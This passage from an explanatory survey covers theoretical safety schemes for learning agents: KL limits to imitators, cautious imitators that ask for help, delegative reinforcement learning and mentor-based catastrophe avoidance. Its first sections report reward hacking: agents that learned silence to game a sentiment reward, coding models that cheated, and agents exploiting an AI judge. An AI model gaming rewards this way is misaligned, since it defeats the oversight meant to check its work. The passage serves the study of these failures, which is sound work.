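Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument in 2024 on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. A small sentiment model scored how positive the student's replies were, and this score was the agent's reward. For each episode of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, measured from the unmodified model.

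The agents learned to say nothing. Silence from the teacher tended to produce silence from the student, and the sentiment model gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget, but after that the unmodified model also predicted more silence, so staying silent used little of what remained.

A divergence of 10 nats roughly matches behaviour the model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that silent teachers are even that common in its training text, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. Longer episodes with the same total budget did not weaken the effect. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 rated the unmodified model above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

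These results support the claim that an agent can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that people don't show. They don't confirm that near-optimal policies are simple in general, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The researchers also did only seven runs and discarded one because the agent had learned too little.

Later experiments have tested KL penalties, but not the theorem itself, with mixed results. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the penalty helped considerably with an ordinary learned reward, but an agent trained on a deliberately pessimistic reward did better without it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), agents exploited an AI judge's flaws to a similar degree at every penalty weight from 0 to 0.1.

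Two papers from late 2026 suggest that when the penalty prevents cheating, it may do so by preventing learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks without a penalty cheated about half the time in one setting. A strong penalty ended the cheating but left accuracy within three points of the untrained model's. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the agent close to the original model's mix of good and bad solutions, which helps only if training would have led to a worse mix. In one of its tests, a stronger penalty cut accuracy from 0.98 to 0.82. *MONA* (2025) makes the more basic objection that an agent's distance from the original model is not directly connected to how dangerous the agent is. Some developers now leave the penalty out, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human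 Feedback* (2026).

### An imitator that asks

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). It keeps a credible set of demonstrator models, built by the same rule as the guardrail's set of theories. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to act with the remaining probability.

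Suppose two models are credible. Under one, the person serves tea 70% of the time and coffee 30%; under the other, 90% and 10%. The imitator serves tea 70% of the time, serves coffee 10% and asks 20%. If one credible model assigned coffee a probability of zero, the imitator would never serve coffee without asking.

As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. This repairs the problem with the direction of the divergence. If $\beta_\alpha$ is the cautious imitator, replacing $\tau(a)$ by something smaller can only raise the divergence, so

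$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta_\alpha)\ge\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

If an agent's KL divergence from this imitator stays within a given limit, its divergence from the person therefore stays within the same limit, and the agent never does anything the person would never do. As with the guardrail, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is the true model's prior weight and $\alpha$ is the cut-off.

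The drawback is that the agent may have no acceptable action. In the tea example, the minima add up to 0.8, so an agent that always chose the drink itself would diverge by at least $-\ln0.8\approx0.22$ nats per choice and exceed a budget of 10 nats at the 45th choice. The designer therefore has to let the agent ask for help.

If $\theta_t$ is the imitator's probability of asking at step $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

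$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\theta_t^3\le\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Since the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite, the imitator asks questions less often over time, though it may never stop. For example, an imitator that asks with probability $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$ meets this condition and asks roughly 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

The same inequality limits how far events can drift from what would have happened with the demonstrator in charge. When the imitator asks, the demonstrator chooses, so the overall probability of any action is at most $1+\theta_t$ times the demonstrator's. Each step therefore adds at most $\theta_t$ to the KL divergence. If the cubes of these numbers have a bounded sum, then the sum of the numbers themselves grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$. The resulting bound on the divergence of the imitator's history from the demonstrator's,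 given that the true model stays in the set, is

$$\mathrm{KL}_t\le C\,t^{2/3}+c$$

where $C$ and $c$ depend on $\alpha$, $w$ and $|A|$. Over a period a thousand times longer, the limit on the total divergence is about a hundred times larger, and the limit per step about a tenth as large. It also follows that events which are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator.

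The theorem's constants are far too large to be useful. In the paper's toy example, an imitator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients and chooses among 531,441 models of the travel agent it is learning from. Over 20 runs, it asked roughly 490 questions per 32,768 steps, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's bound on the sum of cubes in this case is about $2\times10^{50}$. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an informal presentation of the result, suggests that the bounds could be much tighter.

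The guarantee assumes realizability and a well-chosen $\alpha$. The KL bound also requires the demonstrator and the environment to respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. A client who resents getting advice from a machine would violate this requirement.

Restricting the models to programs that run in linear time makes the imitator computable but still intractable. It is also as vulnerable as the guardrail to an approximation that misses a credible model. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble of networks may be a step in the right direction, but they hesitate to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important possibility.

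Roboticists already use a rough version of this idea. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes an earlier method, EnsembleDAgger, that trains several policies and lets the robot act when their choices vary little and their average is close to the expert's action. This comparison requires the expert to supply an action at every step. The method also measures the typical disagreement among the policies, whereas the theorem depends on the most pessimistic one.

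Cohen's thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, applies pessimism to an agent that pursues reward directly. If the agent's mentor would never cause a given novel event, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably avoid causing it too.

### Doing what an adviser might do

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that can learn to outperform the person who helps it. The main danger is a trap, a state in which the agent has permanently lost reward it could have had. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 every round, and pressing the other makes the reward 0 forever. An agent that doesn't know which is which can't safely find out, so no learning rule works in both possible worlds. Many guarantees for reinforcement learning assume that there are no traps.

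Kosoy gives the agent an adviser. In each round the agent either acts or delegates, in which case the adviser acts and the agent watches. The agent starts with a finite list of $N$ equally likely hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior and plans to act optimally under it.
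2. Before each action, it checks that every hypothesis still on its list gives the adviser some chance of taking that action. If not, it delegates, unless its chosen hypothesis has been struck off and another action passes the check.
3. After each round, it updates the posterior and strikes off any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

The adviser must never enter a trap, so any action the adviser might take is safe. In every state, the adviser must also take an optimal action with probability above some $\varepsilon$. This doesn't require skill, since an adviser who chose actions at random would qualify in a world without traps.

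Each delegation gives the agent information about which hypothesis is true, in an amount at least proportional to $\eta\varepsilon$. Since the agent's initial uncertainty is $\ln N$, the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$. The agent also discards hypotheses as it learns, and it discards the true one with probability up to about $\eta N$.

If $\gamma$ is again the agent's discount factor per round, then $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of rounds it cares about. Its regret, meaning how far its average reward falls short of the best possible, satisfies

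$$\text{regret}\le C\left(N^6\ln N\left(\tfrac1\varepsilon+|A|\right)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $\bar t$ measures how harmful recoverable mistakes are. Making the horizon 10,000 times longer reduces the bound on regret to a tenth and increases the number of delegations about tenfold. With ten hypotheses, two actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is uninformative for horizons below about 28 million rounds, even if $C=1$ and $\bar t=0$.

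The theorem covers fully observable environments with finitely many states. It also assumes that the reward is a known function of the state, so it would have to be extended to apply to a value learner, which is uncertain about what people want.

With a finite list of hypotheses, the agent can compute its posterior exactly using $N$ multiplications per round. Step 2 is harder because it depends on whether a probability is exactly zero, which no program can always decide.

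### Safe eventually or safe throughout

An asymptotically safe agent becomes safe in the long run, but it may do harm before then. In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen argues that asymptotic safety may be the most we can prove about a value learner. A learner that can infer almost any utility function could presumably infer, from some finite run of evidence, that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in computer memory, so they have a positive probability of writing exactly this evidence. So nobody can prove that the learner will be safe for its whole life with probability 1. In the long run, however, the share of flipped bits settles at a small value, which a competent learner should be able to handle.

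Cohen calls the risk from cosmic rays worth taking. If the false evidence required 1,000 particular, independent bit flips, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, its probability would be $10^{-9000}$. Deliberate tampering would be much more likely, and a commenter suspects there are many other sources of risk.

In one reply, a commenter argues that probability 1 is the wrong standard and suggests a bound common in learning theory, under which the agent is nearly optimal by some time $T$ except with a small probability. Such bounds are probably available for environments with simple enough structure, though not for environments in general. Another reply cites delegative reinforcement learning, whose regret bound applies from the first round. Cohen clarified that the claim was only that the probability of danger is above zero, which is compatible with both replies.

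Finite-time bounds are more useful when harm is irreversible. Suppose the risk of catastrophe in round $t$ is $1/(t+1)$. The risk falls towards zero, but the probability of surviving $n$ rounds is

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac23\times\dots\times\tfrac{n}{n+1}=\tfrac1{n+1}$$

which is 1% after 99 rounds. Lasting safety requires the risks of all the rounds to add up to something small. For the same reason, being nearly optimal from time $T$ onwards isn't enough, because the catastrophe may already have happened.

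The replies rely on stronger assumptions than Cohen's argument does. The basic delegative theorem requires an adviser who never enters a corrupt state, in which the agent can no longer trust its rewards or the advice. This excludes the event that worries Cohen. According to the discussion, a later version allows corruption with a small probability. The commenters also disagreed about the assumption that an agent can always get back to a nearly optimal course. One thought this usually impossible in the real world, while another replied that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately.

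### Asking without a posterior

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) bounds the total risk of catastrophe without using a posterior. It assumes that what is safe in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If the mentor would take an action in one situation, copying it in another adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations, for some constant $L$. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm and follows its recommendation if the agent has seen the mentor take the same action in a nearby situation, and otherwise asks the mentor for help.

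Plaut and colleagues prove that similarity alone isn't enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks at a rate falling to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks then both shrink to zero as the period gets longer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent that also pursues reward, and proves that its average reward in the limit is at least as high as the mentor's. The paper also points out that Kosoy's method needs a posterior, which is intractable to compute without strong assumptions.

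The agent pays for the simpler computation with more questions. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions in $T$ steps grows as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for $n=1$ and about 530,000 for $n=10$. Most real situations take far more than ten numbers to describe.

The distance measure also has to reflect what matters for safety. Two breakfast orders that differ only in the almond milk must count as far apart if the customer has a nut allergy. Plaut and colleagues answer that the agent only has to recognise unfamiliar situations, which they consider difficult but easier than fully describing what matters.

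### What the human has to supply

| Method | Demands on the human | Inference that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with a KL limit to a Bayesian imitator | Demonstrations before training | Predicting the human's next action |
| Imitator that asks | Acting whenever credible models disagree | A posterior over human policies and a search for every credible one |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Acting when the agent is unsure, never entering a trap, and sometimes acting optimally | An exact posterior over a finite list of environments and advisers |
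| Asking in unfamiliar situations | Acting in each one, by a policy from a known and learnable class | No posterior, but a way to measure similarity |

These methods don't have to infer a utility function from behaviour, but they depend more heavily on the human. In the off-switch game, a robot could gain by deferring to a human who erred a tenth of the time. Kosoy's guarantee assumes an adviser who never makes an irreversible mistake. Plaut and colleagues allow a fallible mentor, but promise only that the agent will be almost as safe as that mentor.

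People also want machines to do things that no human can demonstrate. In the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that imitation stops working for such tasks. Another answers that if we can extend our judgements of reward to a new situation, we can probably extend our idea of normal behaviour there too. The first replies that judgements of reward extend further, since a person can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria without knowing how to achieve it.

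Kosoy's agent can outperform its adviser, but only by choosing well among actions the adviser might take. The horizon it needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the adviser takes the best action. In the example with ten hypotheses, the horizon would need to be about 80,000 times longer if the adviser took the best action once in a million tries than if it did so once in ten.
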